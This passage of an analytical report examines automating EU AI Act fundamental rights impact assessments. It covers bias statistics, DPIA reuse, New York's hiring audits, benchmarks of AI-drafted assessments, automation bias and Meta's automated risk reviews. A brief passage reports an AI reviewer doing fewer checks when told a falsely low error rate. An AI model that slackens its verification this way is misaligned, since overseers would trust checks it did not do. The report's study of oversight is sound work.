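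The processing must be strictly necessary, and the city must be unable to do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The city has to limit and document access, protect the data with measures such as replacing names with codes, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to other parties, which could be a problem if the assessment software runs on another company's servers. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. After that, it could still have the totals for each group but could not check a new subgroup.

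The new article permits deployers to look for bias but does not require them to. A city that would rather not know about bias can leave ethnicity out of its analysis, and its automated assessment will then contain no figures on ethnicity.

Guessing a claimant's group from a name or postcode is a common substitute, but wrong guesses usually make a gap between groups look smaller. If the city's method misclassifies 10% of each group, regardless of whether the system flagged them, the apparent flag rates become 5.1% for A and 8.5% for B, and the ratio falls from 2.0 to about 1.6. Guessing someone's ethnicity may also intrude on their privacy, and legal limits on sensitive data may still apply to the guess.

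### An assessment due before the first log entry

The city would have to write the FRIA before first using the system, so none of the figures in the example would exist yet. There are three partial remedies.

The city could run a pilot, since the Act does not count temporary "testing in real-world conditions" as putting a system into service if it meets the conditions for regulatory sandboxes or other approved tests. The city could also score old claims without acting on the results, which would harm nobody but would not show how caseworkers respond to a flag. Amsterdam's live pilot found biases that its earlier tests had not predicted. But a small pilot may be inconclusive. With 1,000 claims and the example's rates, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 0.6 to 9.4 points, too wide to tell a minor difference from a very large one.

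The provider is another source, because its instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that may lead to risks to fundamental rights. They must also give the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". A provider that sells to fifty cities may be able to pool their results and find problems that no single city has enough claims to detect. But the pooled results may not hold in a new city, and the provider has a commercial interest in publishing good figures.

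The city can also correct its FRIA after launch, under its duty to keep the information up to date. By then it has bought the system and trained its staff, so stopping is harder. Figures collected after launch are most useful if the original assessment made predictions that they could disprove. Before launch, the city could write that the system will flag no group at more than 1.25 times the rate of any other, and that the city will suspend the system if it does. After six months, software could check this prediction in seconds, whereas auditors of British environmental assessments found many predictions impossible to check.

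### Reusing a data protection assessment

Some of the information that logs cannot supply before launch may already be in the city's DPIA. Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, worked out how software could transfer it to a FRIA. In earlier research they had found that 22 of the 25 high-risk uses listed in the AI Act require a DPIA and the other three may. They identified 18 kinds of information in a DPIA, including the purpose, the data, the people concerned, the scale, the legal basis and the safeguards, and compared them with what a FRIA needs.

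| Part of the assessment | What a DPIA can supply | What the FRIA still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Purposes, personal data, people concerned, scale, automated decisions | Training and test data, how the system was built, its user interface, planned changes |
| Necessity and proportionality | Reasons for processing the data | Reasons for using AI for this purpose |
| Risks | Likelihood and severity of risks to people whose data the city processes | Harm to everyone affected, including people the system excludes |
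| Safeguards | Security and other data protection measures | Human oversight, governance, complaints |

The proposed tool would work in five stages. It would determine whether the deployer must carry out a FRIA, import the DPIA, gather the missing information, work out which rights are at stake, and notify the authority. Each stage could be anything from a form to a fully automatic process. An organisation could also write both assessments together instead of completing the DPIA first. The combined form from DPD en xarxa is arranged this way and begins with a single description of the project, the AI system and the organisations involved.

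Pandit and Rintamäki give the example of an automated passport gate. If the gate fails to recognise some passengers because of their racial features, the tool would record that they face exclusion, delay or distress, and link this to the right to non-discrimination. It would then classify the effect on the right, for example as a limitation or a violation. The classification suggests a remedy. If the right is limited, the remedy is to remove the limit or offer another route, such as an officer who checks passports by hand.

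The scheme is useful for sorting information, but it has no clear place for harm caused by a system that works as intended, an area where rights assessments have often been weak. Its list of risks consists of breakdowns, wrong outputs, unauthorised use and attacks. A benefits system that works as the city intended, and suspends payments while caseworkers look into correctly detected but harmless irregularities, would not clearly fit any of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor found the same overemphasis on security failures in the DPIAs it audited. A tool that imported such a DPIA would carry its omissions into the FRIA.

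A DPIA's finding on necessity is also easy to misapply in a FRIA. Pandit and Rintamäki argue that a FRIA should cover necessity, although Article 27 does not use the word. A DPIA may show that the city needs claimants' addresses to run its fraud model without showing that the city needs the model. The 2026 amendment on reusing DPIAs, which came after they wrote, makes their import stage easier to justify legally, but a deployer still has to fill the gaps in the right-hand column.

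### New York's hiring audits

The closest precedent for an assessment computed from records is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use automated tools for employment decisions must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool.

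The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audits cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a poor result. The city's rules also address the timing problem by letting an employer that has never used the tool rely on an audit of other employers' records. Auditors may use test data if the records are too few.

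The result can depend heavily on which outcome is measured. In the benefits example, the favourable outcome is avoiding a flag, and 95% of group A and 90% of group B do so. The New York ratio would be 90 ÷ 95, or 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb from American employment law. Yet the system flags group B twice as often as group A, at 10% compared with 5%. Both calculations are correct, but an automated report that gave only the 0.95 would make a serious disparity look trivial.

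Few employers have posted audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

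New York City did little to find out whether employers were complying with its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

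The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. Even then, the audits would reveal little about how the tools affect the people who work under them. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a separate study of those effects.

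## How good are the assessments that AI systems write?

AI systems write clear prose and are good at listing possible harms. In published tests, they have been worse at working out which rights a harm affects, deciding which harms matter most and getting the facts of a particular case right. Human assessors make the same mistakes, and in two recent experiments people using AI mostly produced work at least as good as the work of people who didn't. Most of the tests used small models or models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what the strongest current models can do.

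### Early experiments with lists of harms

An assessor who starts from a blank page may think only of the most obvious victims. To try to prevent this, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) designed *AHA!* (Anticipating Harms of AI), which uses a grid. The user describes a planned system, and a language model suggests people it could affect, who become the rows. The columns are ways the system could fail, such as wrongly rejecting someone once or repeatedly. For each cell, the software writes the opening of a short scenario in which, say, a job applicant learns that the system has wrongly rejected them. A language model or a paid crowd worker then completes the scenario by describing the harm. For the city's housing-benefit system, one cell might be about the child of a wrongly flagged claimant, and another about a landlord whose tenant's payments have stopped.

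The researchers tried the method on five imaginary systems, including ones for hiring, loans and disease diagnosis, and collected 4,113 examples of harm from GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers. They judged only 7% of the examples meaningless, and crowd workers had written nearly two-thirds of those. In the hiring case, the model and the crowd each produced about 11 kinds of harm per affected group and together produced 13.6, so the model was most useful as an addition to people's own ideas.

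Nine professionals with experience in responsible AI then reviewed the lists. All of them found plausible harms they thought they would have missed, such as the strain on people who moderate online content. But several worried that the tool replaced thinking up harms with sifting through hundreds of them. They also disagreed about whether a team should see the list before or after thinking for itself. Buçinca and colleagues advised against using the tool on its own to fill out an assessment. The grid also has no column for harm caused by a system that works as planned.

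*Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* (Zhang, Skoric and Sileno, 2024) rebuilt the method as an open program, AFRIA, because the original code was not public. AFRIA uses GPT-3.5-turbo and no crowd workers. It also adds steps to name the affected right, propose safeguards, and rate each harm's severity and likelihood.

AFRIA was about as good as the original at describing harms. Of the cells with a sensible scenario, 93.7% contained a meaningful harm. It was much worse at identifying rights. The researchers checked 168 cells, and of those without a faulty scenario, only 58.2% named a right that the harm affected. In one cell, the program wrote that a hiring system that discriminated against applicants would violate the hiring manager's right to non-discrimination. In others, it confused the right to health with the right to life.

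Describing how a rejected applicant might suffer takes mostly everyday knowledge, but identifying which right is at stake requires knowing who holds that right and what legally counts as a violation. A deployer without a lawyer is unlikely to notice a mistake. AFRIA drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so even its correct answers would need to be matched to Charter rights for a FRIA.

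### When every risk is high

AFRIA rated almost every harm as both highly severe and highly likely. Zhang and colleagues made only a preliminary check of these ratings, but ratings that are nearly all the same are little help in setting priorities. Suppose AFRIA lists 60 harms for the city's benefits system, and the city can address only ten before launch. If 57 are rated high on both scales, the city still has to choose ten of those 57 in some other way.

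The way AFRIA asked for the ratings may explain the problem. It asked about each harm separately, after giving the model a story in which the harm had already happened. The model had no information on how often the system made mistakes, so it had little basis for estimating likelihood. The model might do better if it had error rates from a pilot and had to compare the harms. People fill in such tables badly too, as Snap's staff did in the early DPIAs for their chatbot.

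### Templates and outside examples

Other researchers have worked on the report template instead of the text. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) developed a template with 14 practitioners and six compliance experts. They then used practitioners' answers to fill it in for an app that monitors employees' behavior in meetings. Thirteen people rated the template between 3.87 and 4.12 out of 5 on four criteria, and found the report more complete than one with the usual structure.

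One of the criteria was whether the template could be adapted to different uses of AI. Adaptability is useful in a template, but the ratings provide little evidence of whether hundreds of organisations will fill it in with answers specific to their own use of AI or with boilerplate that would suit any use.

Some tools try to make the answers more concrete by using real cases. *RiskLens* (2026) describes two. Farsight finds reports of past AI incidents that resemble what a developer is building, and BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technologies from online articles. A real incident is harder to dismiss than an invented one, but it happened with someone else's system, so the assessor still has to work out whether it could happen with the system being assessed.

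### Drafting environmental statements

*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, is a more demanding test based on American environmental impact statements. Nineteen experts turned 102 sections of published statements into writing tasks, each with instructions, a list of source documents and marking criteria. The original sections averaged almost 1,300 words and covered subjects such as water, wildlife and noise.

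The researchers compared two ways of using 2025 models. In plain retrieval, software finds relevant passages in the sources and the model writes a draft from them. The other method uses a coding agent, which is built mainly to write software but can also open files, search the web, plan the work and check its own draft. Three AI models scored all the drafts from 1 to 5, and experts scored a sample of drafts from 25 of the tasks.

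| System | Clarity, AI judges | Accuracy, AI judges | Clarity, experts | Accuracy, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with plain retrieval | 4.11 | 1.90 | Not marked | Not marked |
| Gemini CLI (Google's agent) | 3.90 | 2.62 | 3.62 | 3.30 |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI's agent) | 4.20 | 2.92 | 3.18 | 3.06 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic's agent) | 4.54 | 3.47 | 4.09 | 4.12 |

The AI judges rated the text from plain retrieval almost as clear as the best agent's, but its accuracy score was below 2, the mark for an incomplete draft with several factual errors. An official who judged the two drafts by how well they read would see little difference between them. Muddled prose can be a sign that a human author has not understood the subject, but officials largely lose that warning when a model writes equally clearly whether or not its facts are right.

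The experts gave the best agent, Claude Code, higher marks than the AI judges did, and rated its accuracy about the same as its clarity. This was partly because the AI judges compared each draft with the published section and tended to mark down newer information, whereas the experts were told to accept it. The experts also saw only the draft that the AI judges had scored highest out of five. Most of them marked tasks they had set themselves, and a second group of experts was stricter about accuracy. Claude Code's drafts were therefore probably more accurate than the AI judges' score of 3.47 suggests, but an agency that uses the first draft it gets should not expect the experts' score of 4.12.

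The experts thought several of Claude Code's drafts were as good as the published text or better, but often too long, which is a problem because Congress has limited most environmental impact statements to 150 pages. They said Gemini CLI tended to use generic NEPA language instead of terms specific to the project, and often put data or citations in the wrong place. They considered some of Codex CLI's drafts usable, but said others would have taken more work to correct than to write from scratch.

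The agents took 8 to 14 minutes per section on average. Acharya and colleagues did not measure how long people would need to check and correct the drafts, so we cannot tell from their results how much time an agency would save. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the tests, and their drafts would probably need less correction.

The test's other limit, which better models would not remove, is that the experts had already done much of the assessing. For a section on land use at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the instructions set out five paragraphs and required a description of how much light the public can see at night, so the agent did not have to realise that night-time light might matter. The equivalent in the city's case would be telling the software to write a paragraph about separated parents with two addresses. The benchmark measures how well an agent writes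 up a subject that someone else has chosen, but many human assessments have failed at choosing the subjects.

The US government has a practical interest in the results. The Department of Energy's policy office helped to fund the benchmark, which one of its national laboratories developed with a co-author from OpenAI. There is little sign that the company's involvement helped its agent, which came last in the experts' marking. Acharya and colleagues report that many agencies have or are developing procedures for reviewing statements written by project sponsors, and they expect this practice to grow. A mining company could have an AI agent draft its statement, and agency staff would have to find the errors. Under the Interior Department's emergency procedures, they might have about 28 days for the whole review.

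### Finding the risks

A privacy assessment depends more on noticing what could go wrong. In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this from a description of the system. They collected 499 privacy impact assessments from five US federal agencies and kept the 73 in which they could separate the description from the analysis of risks. They gave the descriptions to five models and asked each for up to ten risks and ten safeguards per system. Another model then compared the answers with what the agencies had written.

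GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, performed best overall. On average it found 42% of the risks the agency had listed, and 44% of the risks it suggested matched one of the agency's. It did slightly better on safeguards, perhaps because standard measures such as encryption appear in so many assessments.

Overall, the five models missed about 30% of the risks concerning security breaches and unauthorised access, but 91% of those concerning people's ability to see their data, correct it, challenge a decision or obtain a remedy. This would be a serious gap in a FRIA, because a deployer that took its facts from logs and its risks from one of these models could easily leave the part on complaint mechanisms almost empty.

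These scores may underrate the models, because the benchmark treats the agency's assessment as the right answer. A model gets no credit for a real risk that the agency overlooked. The State Department's assessment of the electronic passport did not mention the radio chip, so a model that warned about strangers reading the chip would have lost marks. Zheng and colleagues conclude that current language models are not yet suitable for automating formal privacy assessments. Their results support this for the models they tested, but those were all small, and the best current models are much stronger.

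### People working with AI

Many organisations will have a person and a model write the assessment together. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Privy* with 24 people who developed AI products but were not privacy experts. Each assessed one of two product ideas, a meeting assistant or a feature for choosing who sees a social media post. Half used a tool in which a language model offered suggestions, and the other half followed the same steps in a static template. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the assessments without knowing which tool each person had used.

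| Experts' average rating, out of 6 | With AI suggestions | With a static template |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The safeguards address the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The safeguards are tailored to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| The safeguards are practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

The table shows the largest difference in how well people tailored the safeguards to the product. This is good evidence that help from a language model doesn't have to make an assessment generic. The ratings for tailoring also varied much less in the group with AI, so the suggestions may have been most useful to people who would otherwise have written something vague. But the people in the other group were beginners working from a form, not privacy experts, and neither product idea had the complications of a working system.

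*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compared teams with and without AI in ten workshops with 54 participants. Some teams assessed a chatbot companion and others a system for allocating donated kidneys. For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more benefits, risks and safeguards, and raters found them more plausible and easier to apply. For the kidney system, AI made little difference to quality, though raters thought the safeguards from teams with AI were somewhat more effective.

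The researchers suggest that current AI may be less useful where deep expertise matters. This is plausible, but the raters were people from legal or AI engineering jobs whom the researchers recruited online, and they may not have recognised a particularly good or bad idea about kidney transplants. The researchers also noticed that the risks people thought of themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could or could not do. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, so the experiment tested people working with an assistant. The results could be quite different if the assistant wrote everything.

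### How alike are the drafts?

A model could write a reasonable assessment of each system and still write much the same thing about all of them. Researchers could test for this by giving a model descriptions of 50 different systems and applying the swap test to the assessments it writes. None of these studies did that, but several contain indirect evidence.

Zheng and colleagues ran something close to a swap test on human work. They compared the risks an agency had listed for one system with those in the assessment of another system, chosen at random. About 19% matched, even though the judging model was told to accept only the same problem with the same kind of data. The risks GPT-5.4-mini listed for a system matched the agency's own assessment of that system at about twice that rate, so GPT-5.4-mini was responding at least partly to the particular system.

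Govers and colleagues asked raters to score, from 1 to 3, whether each idea was unique to the system under discussion, which is almost what the swap test measures. For the chatbot, risks averaged 1.89 from teams with AI and 1.87 from teams without it. For the kidney system, teams with AI scored higher on risks (1.96 against 1.75) but lower on benefits (1.90 against 2.09). Overall, AI did not make the ideas more generic, and the ideas from teams without it were not especially specific either.

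The published examples also vary in how specific they are. To illustrate how AHA! works, Zhang and colleagues quote a scenario about an applicant who has the right skills and experience, but whose CV a hiring system wrongly classifies as unsuitable. Nearly all of it would still hold if the job were a loan and the CV were a credit history. The same substitution would not work for another harm collected for AHA!, in which the system wrongly recommends someone for a job, and the person loses the job and then has trouble getting unemployment benefits again. That harm depends on how hiring and benefits interact, and a bank's mistaken approval of a loan would not cause it.

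Officials write generic sentences too. As an example of a privacy risk in a federal assessment, Zheng and colleagues give a warning that an agency might use personal data in ways its purpose does not require. That warning would apply to almost any government database. We can't judge from a few examples how common such sentences are in assessments written by either people or models.

### The human baseline

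AI drafts look worse when compared with an ideal assessment than with the ones people write. Some human-written DPIAs cover security but neglect people's rights, and some environmental assessments make predictions that nobody can check. Even the published statements that Acharya and colleagues used as a standard sometimes lacked citations or contained outdated information about regulations.

A study of data management plans, a related kind of document, suggests that some readers already prefer the AI's version. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires many researchers who apply for funding to submit these plans, which explain how they will store and share their data. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 specialists, mostly librarians and data managers, rated plans by a GPT model significantly higher than human-written samples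 that the NIH provides. Only nine of the 21 were satisfied with the human plans, and only three recognised the GPT plan as AI-written.

A data management plan is easier to write than an impact assessment, because the author describes their own intentions and does not have to predict harm to strangers. But the result still casts doubt on whether a regulator could identify AI-written assessments by their style. The regulator would have to check the facts, as it should with human-written assessments.

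Whether AI improves on human work also depends on whose work it replaces. A small town that would otherwise copy its supplier's brochure could get a much better assessment from a good model. A department with experienced privacy staff has more to lose, especially if it stops consulting them.

Average quality also doesn't show whether assessments share the same mistakes. If 50 towns assess the same benefits system separately, a few may notice the problem with separated parents, and the others could learn from them. But if they all use the same model and its output omits the problem, every town may miss it, even if each assessment is better written than what the town's own staff would have produced.

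## What happens to deliberation when drafting is automated?

Assessors lose little deliberation when software describes a system, computes its error rates and formats the form. They lose more when it also chooses which harms to examine, or when its approval replaces review by a colleague who might have objected. Researchers have hardly studied this in impact assessments. The closest evidence comes from a survey of office workers, experiments with legal and financial documents, and Meta's automation of its own product reviews.

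### The argument

The worry can be put as a short argument:

1. Part of the benefit of an assessment comes from the work of making it.
2. Automation removes that work.
3. So automation removes that part of the benefit.

The Dutch human rights assessments for algorithms give the first premise some support, but much of their value seems to have come from conversation between colleagues. The box-ticking in the EU institutions' DPIAs shows that people can write an assessment by hand without thinking about it, so the useful work may have little to do with writing.

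The second premise depends on which work the software takes over. In the city's assessment of its housing-benefit system, the tasks differ a good deal:

| Task | What an official might learn by doing it | Likely loss if software does it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the system description, formatting, adding cross-references | Usually nothing, though someone describing the process may find that nobody handles appeals | Small |
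| Counting flags and errors | Which figures look odd | Small, if someone reads the figures |
| Choosing which groups and harms to examine | That separated parents often have two addresses | Large |
| Comparing alternatives | That more caseworkers might do the job better | Large |
| Hearing objections from claimants | What the system does to people's lives | Very large |
| Defending the plan to someone who can refuse it | Whether the reasons stand up | Very large |

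The argument therefore doesn't apply to all automation. It applies to a tool that chooses which harms to assess or replaces the people who object, but not to one that fills in the system description. A defender of automation could still reply that officials will think just as hard when they review the software's draft, but whether they do depends on how people behave when given a finished draft.

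### How people check a machine's draft

People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias has led people in aviation and monitoring work to follow a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems it failed to flag. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

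*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. They described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. Each extra point on a scale of confidence that AI could do the task roughly halved the odds that they reported critical thinking. They reported more critical thinking when they were confident that they could do the task themselves or judge the AI's answer. An official who knows the benefits office well is therefore more likely to question a draft than a newcomer, who may need the draft more.

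The survey can't show that AI caused people to think less, because it relied on their own reports, had no comparison group working without AI, and covered everyday tasks such as writing emails, where a quick glance may be enough. It is more informative about the kind of thinking people did. In their written answers, 125 people mentioned checking the output against objective criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources. Only six mentioned working out their goal before they used the tool. Others may have done so without mentioning it, but people who skip this step in an impact assessment don't consider whether the city needs the system.

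Reviewers can check AI output well if the software makes it easy. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, randomly assigned 66 law students to decide, with or without an AI assistant, whether debt-collection files met seven legal requirements. The assistant recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on, so that students could check them against the file. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had avoided.

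The assistant saved the most time where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. On the question of who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning, the saving was smaller and could have been due to chance. Parts of a FRIA resemble the first task, such as checking whether the provider's instructions give error rates for each group. But nobody can look up whether 60 needless investigations per 1,000 claims are justified.

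The law students also had a fixed list of requirements, so unlike an assessor, they didn't have to notice that one was missing. A reviewer can check a wrong figure against the record, but nothing in a draft points to a harm it leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. This goes slightly too far, because a tenants' adviser could read the city's draft and immediately ask about separated parents. But the adviser can do that only because of years of work with tenants, and an official who has handed that kind of work to software will find it harder to spot the omission.

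Better drafts could make checking worse. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs about companies' accounts by looking up individual lines. When the researchers told it that the error rate was 3%, although the true rate was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. In a related test, it caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but it should concern any organisation that plans to have one AI system check another's assessments.

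People may have a similar reason to check less as a tool improves. Suppose 30 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error, and the city's staff catch 80% of those and miss six. If a better tool makes serious errors in only ten drafts, but the staff trust it more and catch only 30% of them, they miss seven.

Software could also prompt people to think by asking them questions. *In With the Old* (2026) found AI promising at noticing when a legal document lacked facts and getting them from the user. But the models sometimes wrote what such a document usually contains instead of following their instructions. In a FRIA, a model could write a standard paragraph about complaints instead of describing the city's unusual appeal procedure.

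Some evidence also suggests that AI narrows the range of ideas. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which people using generative AI produced less diverse results for the same task than people without it. The workshops on chatbots and kidney allocation found no general loss of specificity, but they measured whether each idea fitted the system, not whether different teams had the same ideas. Lee and colleagues also warn against treating variety as a measure of thought, since someone may consider a draft carefully and then use it unchanged.

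### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has automated this kind of work on a large scale. For years, teams of reviewers examined new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that the reviewers asked whether a feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading or toxic content. A feature could not go out to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it.

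The privacy part of these reviews is a legal duty. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, imposed a privacy order on Facebook. In 2019 the US government alleged that Facebook had broken the order. By the FTC's account, the alleged violations included failing to run a privacy programme reasonably designed to address the risks. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting the allegations.

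The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) sets new terms requiring the company to carry out a privacy review before each new or modified product, service or practice. If the privacy risk is material, the company must also write a report on the risks and safeguards. An independent assessor examines the whole programme every two years for 20 years.

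The clause on reviews doesn't require a person to do them, and it covers only users' information. "Integrity" in the order means protecting that information from corruption, whereas Meta also uses the word for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. The order therefore doesn't require Meta to keep its reviews of those problems.

In May 2025 Allyn and Bond reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" that listed the risks and the requirements to meet. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those that posed new kinds of risk or whose teams asked for a review.

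Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", kept human expertise for new and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. They also suggested that decisions about products and user data in the EU would stay with the company's Irish headquarters.

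Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected less "scrutiny and opposition" and therefore more harm. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the privacy group EPIC, argued that AI was not suited to the task. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable, saying that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI because people can do only so much in the time, but that people must still check the systems.

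Krieger's objection seems to identify the main danger, which is that engineers no longer have to persuade a sceptical colleague who can delay the launch. Meta loses little if its experts only stop spending hours on intake forms. The product team can still ask for that colleague's opinion, but it has a reason not to, much as an organisation has a reason to grade its own privacy risk as medium.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, its chief privacy and compliance officer for product, explained that technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports more than 100 cuts. It notes that the quoted parts of Protti's memo mention automation, not AI, and that Meta had hired heavily in earlier years, so AI may not explain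 all the cuts.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) gave Meta's own account the following March. Meta does tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI fills in documents in advance, finds the relevant legal requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases it does a "first pass", and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest cases. Manual processes are meant to be "the fallback".

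Finding problems before the code is finished is an advantage, since late timing has weakened many assessments. But Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" without giving an error rate, the number of products that changed, or how often experts overrule the AI. Meta has disclosed more about content moderation. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement that its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average. Employees had complained, however, that AI moderation missed nuance. Outsiders need at least that much information to judge the risk reviews.

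Meta's other recent troubles are inconclusive. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* cites a Reuters investigation that found major technical and security incidents had risen 40% in a year, as AI agents wrote more of the company's code. The article doesn't mention the risk reviews, and Meta was changing much else at the time. Supervision of the privacy order is also now in dispute. According to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that only the court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement.

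### What cheap drafts could add

The case for automation is strongest where the alternative is no assessment at all. A quick first draft could help organisations that have done few assessments or struggle to find the time, but there is no good evidence yet that automated drafting has led any of them to assess more projects.

The claim that AI points out harms people would miss has better support, from the professionals who tried AHA! and from the workshops on a chatbot companion. A small town with no privacy lawyer may deliberate more by reading a long list of possible harms than it would have otherwise.

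Software can also update an assessment whenever the system changes, which some organisations never do. Protti says that Meta's program monitors products as they evolve. Updates help only if someone reads them and can act on them. If the city's software reports every month that group B's flag rate has risen but nobody opens the report, the city keeps a better record without changing the system.

The least certain outcome is that organisations will spend the time they save on consultation. Worledge and colleagues showed that AI can save reviewers' time, but managers decide how to use it. They can send officials to meet claimants, give officials more forms, or employ fewer officials. Meta's cuts show that job losses are a real possibility. An organisation that never meant to consult anyone is unlikely to start because drafting takes less time.

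### Safeguards for human judgement

A city that wants automated drafts but still wants its officials to deliberate could make them write first. They would list the harms they expect and say whether they would go ahead, and why. The software could save their answer with a date before showing them its draft. In an earlier experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, making people wait for the AI's output, or update it interactively, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the experiment did not involve impact assessments.

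Separate lists also help with the problem of omissions. Suppose the officials list 8 harms and the software lists 12, with 5 on both lists, which makes 15 different harms. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and the same calculation works here:

estimated total = 8 × 12 ÷ 5 ≈ 19

By this estimate, about four harms are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes the lists are independent, whereas obvious harms tend to be on both and obscure ones on neither. Still, the estimate gives the city a reason to keep looking. If the officials had read the software's list first and copied all 12 harms, the estimate would have been 12, and the city would have wrongly concluded that it had found everything.

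The city could also reserve certain questions for people. Software may supply figures, but a named official should decide whether the city needs the system, whether another method would do, and whether the harm to wrongly flagged claimants is justified. A written rule is hard to enforce, because the official can paste in a chatbot's answer. This is harder to hide in a meeting where a colleague from outside the project asks questions and can withhold approval. The Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms already has colleagues discuss most of these questions.

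Meta also reserves some decisions for people, but its rule depends on how well it separates new and complex cases from routine ones. People could test this by reviewing a random sample of the cases classed as routine, without seeing the software's decision. If they found no serious mistakes in 60 cases, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes was below 5%. That would be reassuring for menu changes, but much less so for features aimed at children.

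Consultation is the hardest part to replace. Article 27 doesn't require it. The AI Act's recitals, which explain the law but impose no duties, say only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. The active participation that CECU wants would have influence only if it started before the city signed the contract. The city should also ask claimants what worries them before showing them a list of harms, for the same reason that officials should write first.

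A language model can play a separated parent and write a plausible complaint, which could help officials prepare for a meeting. But the complaint wouldn't be based on how this benefits office treated anyone last month, and only a real claimant can come back a year later to ask why the city broke its promise. The Amsterdam panel's objection to the welfare-fraud model mattered partly because the city had asked its members for advice and then had to answer them. If software summarises consultation comments, the city should keep the originals too, because a summary may reduce a detailed objection to a phrase such as "some concerns about privacy".

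Finally, the assessment should record dissent and rejected alternatives. The court order against Facebook contains a good model. When a product poses a material privacy risk, the company must list in its report any other safeguards it knew of but did not adopt, and explain why it did not adopt each one. A team that has to explain why it didn't collect less data will at least have to consider it. But the duty covers only "known" safeguards, so a team that never looked for any has nothing to explain.

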